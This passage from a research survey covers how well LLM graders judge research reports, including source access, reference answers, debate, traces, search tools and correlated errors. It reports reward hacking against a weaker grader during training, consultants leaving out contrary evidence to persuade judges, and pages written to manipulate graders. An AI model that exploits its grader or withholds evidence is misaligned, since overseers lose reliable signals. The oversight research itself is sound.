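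The source helped most with errors that readers can't find from the text alone. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 error categories by where the evidence for each is found. The source raised recall by 21 points on average for errors whose evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. This supports DREAM's practice of grading writing quality without outside evidence.

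### How much of the source a grader needs

For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The grader's recall was 0.908, 98% of the 0.927 it reached with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. When they gave the grader the other 89% of the source instead, false alarms nearly tripled.

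When the grader had the right source, adding up to ten unrelated documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. Replacing that source with one from a different question did much more harm. In a separate run, the grader raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with the wrong one.

A grader that has the right source may not need to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also built a checker from a small model that only judges whether one statement follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 93% of the errors, compared with 92% for Gemini, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. However, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct summaries that paraphrased their source.

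These results count against general parity, since a simple program with the right text can do some of the same work as a much more capable grader. But the program could pick out the best 11% only because the dataset had already supplied the right document. Nobody has supplied that document for a new research report, and the result with the wrong source shows how much a badly chosen one could harm the grading.

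### When a reference answer helps and when it hurts

Many developers already have a reference answer for each question, which would be convenient evidence for the grader. Kumar and colleagues tried this on the news summaries, using a human-written summary as the reference.

| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
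| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

The reference alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. This is probably because two good summaries of an article can include different facts. If a summary correctly mentions a witness whom the reference leaves out, a grader that relies on the reference will call the sentence unsupported. Comparing two short summaries is also easier than finding the right passage in an article, which may be why the grader relied on the reference even when it had both.

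On HaluEval questions with a single right answer, the result was the opposite. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer largely repeats it.

A research report is more like a news summary than a one-word answer, so giving the grader a reference report as evidence is risky. RACE uses its reference as a standard for comparing marks, not as evidence, so the summary results don't show that the reference harms RACE's grading. But RACE could still give a report too little credit for good material that the reference lacks.

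*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving graders a reference answer on another kind of work, planning a series of calls to business software. Each of the 3,808 tasks has a correct sequence of calls, and a program scores each plan against it. Six grading models scored the same plans with and without seeing the correct sequence. The researchers measured how closely each model's scores matched the program's, where 100% is a perfect match.

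Seeing the correct sequence raised the match by about 3 points for two open models, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think the latter two models followed the order of calls in the reference too strictly and marked down plans that would have worked equally well. As a check, they gave Gemini the correct sequence for an unrelated task. On one set of hard requests, Gemini scored 78.9% with either the right sequence or the unrelated one, and 84.6% with neither. In the main results, its score with the right sequence was 82.2%, so the exact tie is doubtful, but even this higher score is below its score without a reference.

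When the requests were vague and the graders had no reference, using a stronger grader helped little. Verma and colleagues report that all six graders fell between 77% and 82%. Their full results range more widely, from 69% to 85%, but mostly because of which of five models wrote the plan. For plans by any one model, the six graders were within about 4 points of one another.

The instructions contributed to this by requiring graders without a reference to start from full marks, which works for good plans but gives bad ones too high a score. Starting from half marks instead raised the average match by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest planners but by no more than 1 point for the others.

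### When the subject acts on the verdict

A wrong verdict does more damage if the subject then revises its work to satisfy the grader. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to IFEval, a set of requests with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or particular keywords. The grader commented on each response, the model that wrote it revised it, and the program counted the requirements the new version met. They repeated the experiment on HaluEval questions and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

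| Feedback to the subject | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a grader without the needed material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From a grader with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| From a program that knows which answers fail | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, advice from the uninformed grader led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that it had already met. When the model was only asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The advice therefore led the model to change things that were right without helping it find its real mistakes. On a smaller set of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell with each of three rounds, from 85% to 68%.

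The IFEval test was unusually harsh because the uninformed grader saw only the response, not the request. When it saw the request with the formatting requirements removed, its advice still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. The HaluEval test is closer to how a static grader judges a research report, since the grader knew the question and lacked only the source. Its advice lowered accuracy there too, but the bare request to revise lowered it almost as much, so some of the harm may come from asking a model to revise at all. The arithmetic results also suggest this, because the bare request did far more harm than the uninformed grader.

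Even with the material, Gemini gave feedback that slightly lowered the arithmetic scores. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, informed feedback raised scores on all three sets by 6 to 16 points, while uninformed feedback again lowered all three.

Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the bar they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. The broad contrasts mostly held, including the gap between graders with and without the source and the harm from uninformed feedback. Most attempts to predict the size of an effect from theory failed. The results are therefore good evidence that missing material matters, but a developer can't use them to calculate how much it will matter on a new task.

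### Letting the subject or two debaters supply the evidence

In these experiments the dataset supplied the evidence. If nobody has collected it in advance, the subject could present it, since the subject has already done the reading. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this at Google DeepMind with models that are now old. In one group of tasks, a grader had to choose between two answers to a question about an article that it couldn't see. It got help in one of two ways:

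- In consultancy, one model that had read the article argued for one answer, and the grader could ask it questions.
- In debate, two models that had read the article argued for opposite answers.

In both cases the models could quote the article, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Three of the four graders chose the right answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy or with no help. But every grader did best when it read the article itself. On tasks with no hidden article, such as mathematics, debate improved little or not at all on answering directly.

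Consultancy had a more serious weakness. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the grader was just as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. Genuine quotations don't prevent this, because the consultant can leave out passages that contradict its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with human judges in which many errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. A research report resembles consultancy because one system picks the sources and argues from them. An opponent would have a reason to point out what the report left out.

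Later work has tested how much a critic helps a grader that can already see all the evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker grader decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the grader's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the grader at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the grader checked its objections instead of simply trusting them. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. These conditions are tentative because the study tested only five pairings.

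A critic can also protect a grader during training, when the model being graded learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its grader. Without a critic, the grader's marks rose while the share of correct answers fell. With one, the grader's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because the grader favored length. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time.

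Debate seems to help people more reliably than it helps models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects before and after reading a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a modest result since guessing would be right half the time. A single consultant made no significant difference to people's accuracy. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance.

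None of these studies had debaters argue over a research report. In such a debate, the opponent would probably have to run its own searches, so the opponent rather than the grader would need the tools.

### The subject's trace as evidence

A developer can also give the grader the subject's trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps a grader explain a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the component responsible and the step where each run went wrong. The grader had to identify both. The grader had the correct answer to the task, so it didn't have to work out whether the run had failed.

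| Grader | Component found, outputs only | Component found, full trace | Step found, outputs only | Step found, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole record at once | 51% | 62% | 16% | 28% |
| Looks through the record with tools | 54% | 66% | 17% | 30% |
| Can also rerun parts of the system | not tested | 67% | not tested | 33% |

The full trace, which includes each component's inputs and the system's design, added 11 to 13 points. Once the grader had the full trace, tools for looking through it added 2 to 4 points, and being able to rerun the system added another 1 to 3. For this task, more complete evidence helped much more than more tools did. Even so, the best grader found the decisive step in only a third of cases.

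*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains why a full trace may still not be enough. Suppose an agent reads a misleading page and later gives a wrong answer. To find out whether the page caused the error or the agent would have made it anyway, a developer has to restore the agent to the same point, remove the page from its history and let it continue.

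A research agent's trace can show where a citation error began. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research agents on 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. Each agent has several components, including searchers, researchers that write notes, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. Their method compares a faulty sentence in the final report with what the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator passed the material on correctly, the method checks the component that supplied it, and so on back to the original web page. It reads the pages saved in the trace, so it doesn't fail when a page has changed or is behind a paywall.

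In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors traced in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The method works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it attributes the error to the orchestrator even if an earlier component also made a mistake. It matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sampled sentences. Guided by these results, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the improvement is uncertain.

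A trace can also show that an agent found evidence and then ignored it, which the finished report doesn't show. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured this for six research agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to produce errors. They grouped the retrieved passages by content, ranked the groups by relevance, and penalized an agent for ignoring a highly ranked group while using lower ones. The agents scored from 0.10 to 0.48, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Salesforce's agent scored best, but Zhan and colleagues suggest this may be because it retrieved a narrower range of material and so had less to ignore. The measure could therefore favor an agent that searches too little.

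The same study compared each claim with the pages the agent had retrieved. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in any of them. The comparison can't show which claims were true, because Zhan and colleagues treat the search engine as an outside source and don't check what it missed. Some companies also withhold part of the trace. Grok's web interface didn't show its planning steps, so the researchers couldn't score its plans.

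The out-of-date TikTok report would do well on this comparison because its claims would match the pages the agent had read. The trace would show that none of those pages was recent, a good reason for suspicion, but it wouldn't contain the current deadline. Somebody would still have to run a search the agent had not run, or already know the date.

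## Comparisons of tool-using graders with human experts

Developers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. The best-known early tests of graders that can search or open files date from 2024. Reported agreement was high, but it means little if the people had worse evidence than the grader.

### SAFE and the crowd workers

Findeis and colleagues based their fact checker on SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. Like their checker, SAFE splits a long answer into single facts and checks each one by searching. It also drops facts that are irrelevant to the question and runs five Google searches per fact by default.

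According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If every verdict they agreed on was correct, SAFE was right about 93% of the facts and the raters about 79% at most. Both figures are upper limits, because SAFE and a rater can agree on a wrong verdict.

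SAFE's developers called this performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The raters, whose labels came from an earlier project called FActScore, were also limited to preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 786 facts from biographies. This time three people with full internet access checked each fact, and their majority verdict was the label.

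| Checker | Where it looks | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's automatic checker | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per fact | 84.5% |
| BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own checker | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% |

FActScore's checker rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it looked only at the Wikipedia page of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which doesn't mention the director. Wider access to evidence solves that problem, but BAFE did better than SAFE with fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues think SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and distracting snippets, while a full Wikipedia page gave the model more context. Biographies suit a checker that starts with Wikipedia, so BAFE's lead might not carry over to research reports.

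### A grader that opens the files

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested an agentic grader on software instead of prose. Three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) each attempted 55 small AI projects with 365 requirements in all, such as saving a model's accuracy in a particular file. To check a requirement, the grader maps the project's files, finds and reads the relevant ones, picks out useful passages from the agent's trace, and decides whether the agent met the requirement.

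Three experts independently judged every requirement, then debated their differences until they agreed. The table shows the share of requirements on which each grader matched that consensus. Both automatic graders had access to the trace.

| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static grader | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agentic grader | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| One expert, on average | 89% | 85% | 86% |
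| Majority of the three experts | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The static grader's 69% agreement with the consensus on MetaGPT is lower than the 78% that a grader would have reached by failing every requirement, because MetaGPT met only 22% of them.

The agentic grader's lead over a single expert depends largely on one of the three experts, who matched the consensus only 76% to 83% of the time. The other two did at least as well as the grader on MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot, and slightly worse on OpenHands. The experts also had an advantage because they helped form the consensus.

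The experts took 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues price at $1,297.50, assuming a wage of only $15 an hour. The agentic grader took two hours and cost $30.58, about a dollar more than the static grader.

Not every added ability helped. On OpenHands's projects, a version that only answered the question matched the consensus 65% of the time. Adding the project map raised agreement to 76%, reading files raised it to 82%, and locating the relevant files raised it to 90%. Adding a search for code snippets lowered it to 86%, possibly because the projects were small enough to read without one. A version with a planning step scored 88.5%, and one with a memory of earlier verdicts scored 88.0%. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that the memory let one wrong verdict lead to others. But a drop from 90% to 88% is only about eight of 365 verdicts, so the harm from planning and memory is uncertain.

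### Mind2Web 2 and its rubric trees

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), from Ohio State University and Amazon, is a benchmark of 130 web research tasks, many with answers that change over time. Each task has its own grading program, which a language model drafts and people correct. The program extracts claims and links from an answer, opens the cited pages and has a model check the claims against them.

The rubric is a tree. Each item at the bottom is a yes/no check, and each item above it gets a score from the items below. Some items are critical, which means that the item above scores zero if they fail. The rule is:

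- If any critical item fails, the score is 0.
- If all critical items pass, the score is the average of the non-critical items.
- If there are only critical items and all pass, the score is 1.

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, and only the budget is critical. An answer with four suitable pieces scores 0.8 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it doesn't. DREAM's coverage score weights every item equally, so it can't give one requirement this much influence.

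To test the graders, one person repeated 720 of the bottom-level checks, on two answers to each of 15 tasks. The person and the graders disagreed on 35. A developer of the grading programs reviewed those 35 with the evaluator and attributed 27 to human error. Of the other eight, three were model mistakes, four arose because a page hid the relevant text in a collapsed section, and one because two sources gave different years. The benchmark's developers count seven of these as grader errors and report that the graders were right 99.03% of the time.

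Agreement before that review was 95.1%. The higher figure assumes that the person and the grader were right on all 685 checks where they agreed, which nobody re-examined. It also relies on a developer to settle disputes about the developers' own system. Even at 99% agreement, if errors are independent, about 28% of answers would have at least one wrong check in a tree with 34 bottom-level checks, the average for these tasks. A mistake on a critical item can reduce the whole score to zero.

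### How experts judge claims in their own fields

*DeepFact*, from March 2026, directly measured how accurately human experts label claims in reports. The experts were specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each picked the three reports they felt most confident about from six on their own topics. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. One planted error, for example, swapped the findings of two studies on antibiotic resistance in soil. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, even though their full pay depended on doing well on them.

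The specialists did worse than someone who rejected every claim would have. Of the 143 claims, 120 were false, so rejecting them all would have scored 84%. The specialists got 56 wrong, and since only 23 claims were true, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. When the researchers later revealed the tests and how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so the claims were clear enough and the specialists had missed the errors.

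The researchers then tried a procedure they call audit-then-score, which treats the human labels as a draft:

1. An agent judges every claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor, here the specialist, compares this case with the existing one and accepts the change if the agent's is stronger.
4. The researchers update the labels and only then score the agent against them.

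The specialists knew that the agents could be wrong but not how good each one was. In the first audit, the agent was SmolAgents, a general research agent running on GPT-4.1. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of hidden tests:

| Before the audit | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
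| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 32 of the agent's 40 good corrections and resisted 19 of its 23 bad ones, so they were not just deferring to it. Their accuracy rose to 80%, compared with 73% for the agent alone. Two further audits with stronger agents raised the specialists' accuracy to about 86% and then 90.9%.

The audit re-examined disagreements, so it did not correct mistakes that the specialist and the agent both made (last row of the table). DeepFact could count these 16 cases because it used hidden claims with known answers. The test of Mind2Web 2's graders had no such claims, so it cannot show how many errors the person and the grader shared.

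No group of specialists looked at the claims again without an agent's evidence, so some of the improvement may have come from the re-examination itself. The three audits took only about a third of the specialists' total time, since each round left fewer disputes.

The researchers also used agents instead of specialists as auditors. The combined verdicts were more accurate than those of the agent under review, and a weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. The researchers conclude that the available evidence limited the result more than the auditor's skill did. An auditor may therefore not need to be as capable as the agent it audits if that agent has to present its evidence and another system has already presented a competing case.

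### The same tools with very different results

The researchers used the resulting labels to compare several automatic checkers. Their own, DeepFact-Eval, is the checking agent that reads the whole report. It writes up to five search queries at a time, and a cheaper model summarizes the documents found. The agent then asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details the summaries left out. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

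GPT-Researcher is an existing research agent that the researchers used as a checker. All three checkers below ran on GPT-4.1 and could search the web. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 80% | about 0.60 |
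| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 22% | about 0.61 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 75% | about 0.82 |

DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 27.5 points higher than SAFE's and 14.3 points higher than GPT-Researcher's, even though the checkers had equal access to search. SAFE rejected most claims, including sound ones, because it looks for a short passage that confirms each fact, and claims in research reports often depend on evidence spread across a whole document. GPT-Researcher accepted almost anything on a related topic. It scored higher than SAFE mostly because about 60% of the claims were supported. By balanced accuracy, the two were about equally poor.

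GPT-Researcher's accuracy fell slightly, to 68.3%, with a larger search budget. DeepFact-Eval processes about ten times as much text as GPT-Researcher, but a version that checks ten related claims together costs about the same as GPT-Researcher and reached 76.3% accuracy. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy also depended on the underlying model. It scored 87.2% with GPT-5 and 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model.

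The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAFE, which judges single facts while the labels apply to whole sentences. The researchers counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any fact in it. If SAFE wrongly rejects 10% of supported facts, it will reject about a third of supported sentences that contain four facts.

DeepFact-Eval also helped write the labels used to score it. It was the agent in the last two audits, so the specialists could have adopted some of its mistakes. No other checker outperformed it on the hidden tests, whose answers did not depend on any agent, so the ranking probably holds, though the size of the lead may not.

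DeepFact-Eval still makes mistakes that more searching might not fix. For example, it checked a claim that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts. It found a paper that described an earlier study this way and accepted the claim, but a specialist rejected it because the earlier study had used existing language models.

### How often experts agree about whole reports

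For whole reports, researchers compare graders with experts' preferences. If the experts often disagree, even a perfect grader will seem flawed.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. The experts ranked pairs of reports in the same order 79% of the time. If one report in each pair really is better and each expert independently picks it 88% of the time, two experts will agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of pairs. A grader that always picked the better report would then agree with each expert on only 88% of pairs.

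The same calculation for *DeepResearch Bench*, where experts agreed 68% of the time, gives a limit of about 80%. RACE reached 71% in the original test, so a better grader could have scored at most about nine points higher. Averaging more experts' ratings would raise the limit only if their mistakes differ. If the experts all favor fluent reports, a grader with the same preference can exceed the calculated limit without being any better.

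Han and colleagues tested five language models that read the reports without searching. The table shows the models' average agreement with the experts as the researchers added more instructions.

| What the grader had | Same order as experts | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 68% | 0.63 |
| Broad areas of quality to consider | 77% | 0.66 |
| A fixed rubric with 101 items | 76% | 0.64 |
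| The rubric and an expert's notes on the task | 84% | 0.73 |
| Another expert | 79% | 0.81 |

When given notes listing what a good report on the question should contain, the graders agreed with experts on which of two reports was better more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the graders' scores correlated less with the experts' scores than the experts' scores did with each other. A claim that a grader has reached human level can therefore depend on which measure its developers choose. The notes helped considerably, while the long rubric added nothing by itself. This is another case where supplying knowledge in advance helped a static grader.

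Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found much lower agreement. Five experts, four of them in computer science, ranked sets of three reports on computer science questions. Experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs of reports, and the grader agreed with them on 51.6%. The study counted a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other didn't, which explains part of the low agreement between experts. Hwang and colleagues write that half credit for such cases would raise the 55.0% to 82.9%. That can't be right, because even half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%.

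Measured agreement also depends on which reports are compared. Agreement rose substantially when Hwang and colleagues restricted the comparison to one strong, one middling and one weak system. A grader tested on very different systems can therefore seem more reliable than an equally good one tested on similar systems. Among the benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues surveyed, agreement between experts ranged from 55% to 84% in those that reported a percentage.

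Experts also disagreed because they valued different things. One expert's preferences followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims. Agreement improved when people and the grader answered the same narrow question. In one test, the grader's completeness score matched the experts' overall preference on only 25% of pairs, but matched their completeness ratings on 58%. When the experts and the grader also checked the same claims, they agreed on 69% to 75% of citation judgments. Raters of DREAM's criteria likewise agreed more about verifiability than about relevance.

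The grader agreed less often with the more specialized experts. It matched 65.0% of the preferences of experts who chose questions in or near their field (60 pairs), but only 57.3% when experts had written the questions themselves, often from their own research (75 pairs). With so few pairs, this difference could be chance. In a follow-up on which passages were irrelevant, the less specialized experts more often switched to the grader's verdict after reading its reasons, while the more specialized experts more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. A test that lets people revise their labels after seeing the grader's reasons, as the test of Mind2Web 2 did, may therefore overstate the grader's accuracy if those people don't know the subject well.

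### What agreement proves when people could not check

Hwang and colleagues' experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports, or about 16 minutes per report. In DeepFact's pilot study, a single difficult claim could take hours to check, and a report could contain hundreds of claims. Hwang and colleagues' experts, like those for *DeepResearch Bench*, therefore can't have checked most of the facts.

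When experts only read the report, a developer who chooses the grader that agrees with them most can end up with the less accurate one. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and an expert notices five of the false ones. A grader that accepts every claim agrees with the expert on 95 claims but is right about only 80. A grader that searches and flags 18 of the false claims, including the expert's five, agrees with the expert on only 87 but is right about 98.

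Labels from ExpertQA, an older dataset, suggest that this happens in practice. Experts had judged sentences from language models' answers to questions in the experts' own fields. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 sampled labels. After the researchers set aside sentences that stated no checkable fact, experts judged 30 of the disputed ones again with search engines and language models, without seeing the original label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict. They agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. One expert had originally accepted the claim that an in-memory database keeps nothing on disk, although many such databases save data there. All 30 sentences were disputed, so the result doesn't mean that most of ExpertQA's labels are wrong. But a test that treated those labels as the truth would have counted these 28 verdicts as mistakes by the grader.

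Agreement with unaided readers is more informative about qualities they can judge from the page, such as clear writing or a sensible structure. For facts, the value of agreement depends more on what the readers could look up. An expert who reads the out-of-date TikTok report without searching may well approve the January 2025 deadline. A grader that correctly rejects the deadline after finding the December extension would then lose a point for disagreeing with the expert.

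## Errors and costs that come with a grader's tools

A grader can correct an expert about the TikTok deadline only if its search returns the news from December 2025. The search results depend partly on the search service, the wording of the query and the day.

### Searches that miss the right page

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared search services with the same grading model. The grader had to decide whether a multiple-choice test question was already online, where a model could have memorized it. A program searched for the question with its correct answer, and the grader looked for a copy in the results. The reference labels came from people who had looked for the same 229 questions in four search engines.

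| Search service | GPT-5's accuracy | Online questions found |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.71 | about 56% |
| Serper | 0.68 | about 55% |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | about 38% |
| Exa | 0.59 | about 29% |
| Tavily | 0.58 | about 27% |
| Brave | 0.54 | about 17% |

The last column follows from the published accuracy and F1 scores. About 54% of the questions were online, so a grader that always answered "online" would have matched the accuracy of GPT-5 with Brave. The choice of model mattered much less. With Google's results, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4.5 Sonnet lowered accuracy by at most 0.02.

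Most of the grader's errors were failures to find questions that were online. When GPT-5 used Google and reported that a question was online, it was right 86% of the time. Balepur and colleagues found that Google's search API returns only some of the pages that its public search engine shows, so people could find copies that never appeared in the grader's results.

The gap between search services is probably smaller for ordinary fact-checking, because many pages can confirm a well-known fact, while this comparison counted only copies of the question. But a recent or obscure claim may have only one or two good pages. The SAGE grader also agreed less with people when it used Tavily instead of Serper.

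Requesting more results from the same search service may not help. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues varied the number of results given to a grader that gives a verdict only if it is certain enough. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the grader could judge 48% of a stronger model's answers with three results per search but only 36% with nine. On three other question sets, the number of results made almost no difference. A developer would probably learn more by testing several services on claims whose answers are already known.

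### Searches that return misleading pages

Searching can also make a judgment worse, as five experiments with people showed (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). American participants judged whether popular news articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. Professional fact-checkers supplied the labels. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of articles people rated as true.

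| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| The same, 3 to 6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| The same, new articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| Separate groups, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more willing to believe both true and false articles. In the three experiments where the same people judged an article twice, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones. In the first of these experiments, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article accepted it after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed their minds.

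Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Unreliable sites often copy one another's stories and phrases, so a search for a distinctive phrase can bring up several pages that seem to confirm the claim independently. For example, one false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches for "famine" that included the word "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that left it out.

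The same thing happened across the articles in the fifth experiment. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Leaving out the original article reduced these figures to 57% and 18%. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. But the researchers didn't assign the search results at random, so these people may also have differed in other ways, such as their skill at searching.

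Language models may weigh sources differently from people, but a grader that pastes a claim into a search engine makes the same mistake as a person who pastes a headline, which is a good reason for DREAM's neutrally worded queries. If no reliable source has covered the topic, better wording can't help, and the grader should call the claim unverifiable. A retrieved page can also contain text written to manipulate the grader, so developers need to make sure the grader treats such text as evidence and never as instructions.

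### Mistakes that the grader shares with its subject

Even with good search results, a grader may overlook an error because it would have made the same one. To measure how similar two models' mistakes are, researchers compare how often the models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

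Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 0.82. If their observed agreement is 0.94, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement.

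In one study, nine models graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without reference answers or search. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which the researchers used to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to each grader's. All nine graders gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, and the correlation between marks and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

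A panel of graders helps less than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent graders that would be equally informative is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine graders, which made them worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

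A grader from another developer should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors. But it also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors overlapped especially strongly among the best graders, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the overlap extended even to a different kind of grading model. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring how much the graders' errors overlap on a small set of trusted examples before combining their votes.

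These results don't show what happens when the grader and the agent it grades share a search engine. Sharing one could correct a mistake both would otherwise make, or it could lead both to make the same mistake. Giving the grader a different search service would be an easy precaution.

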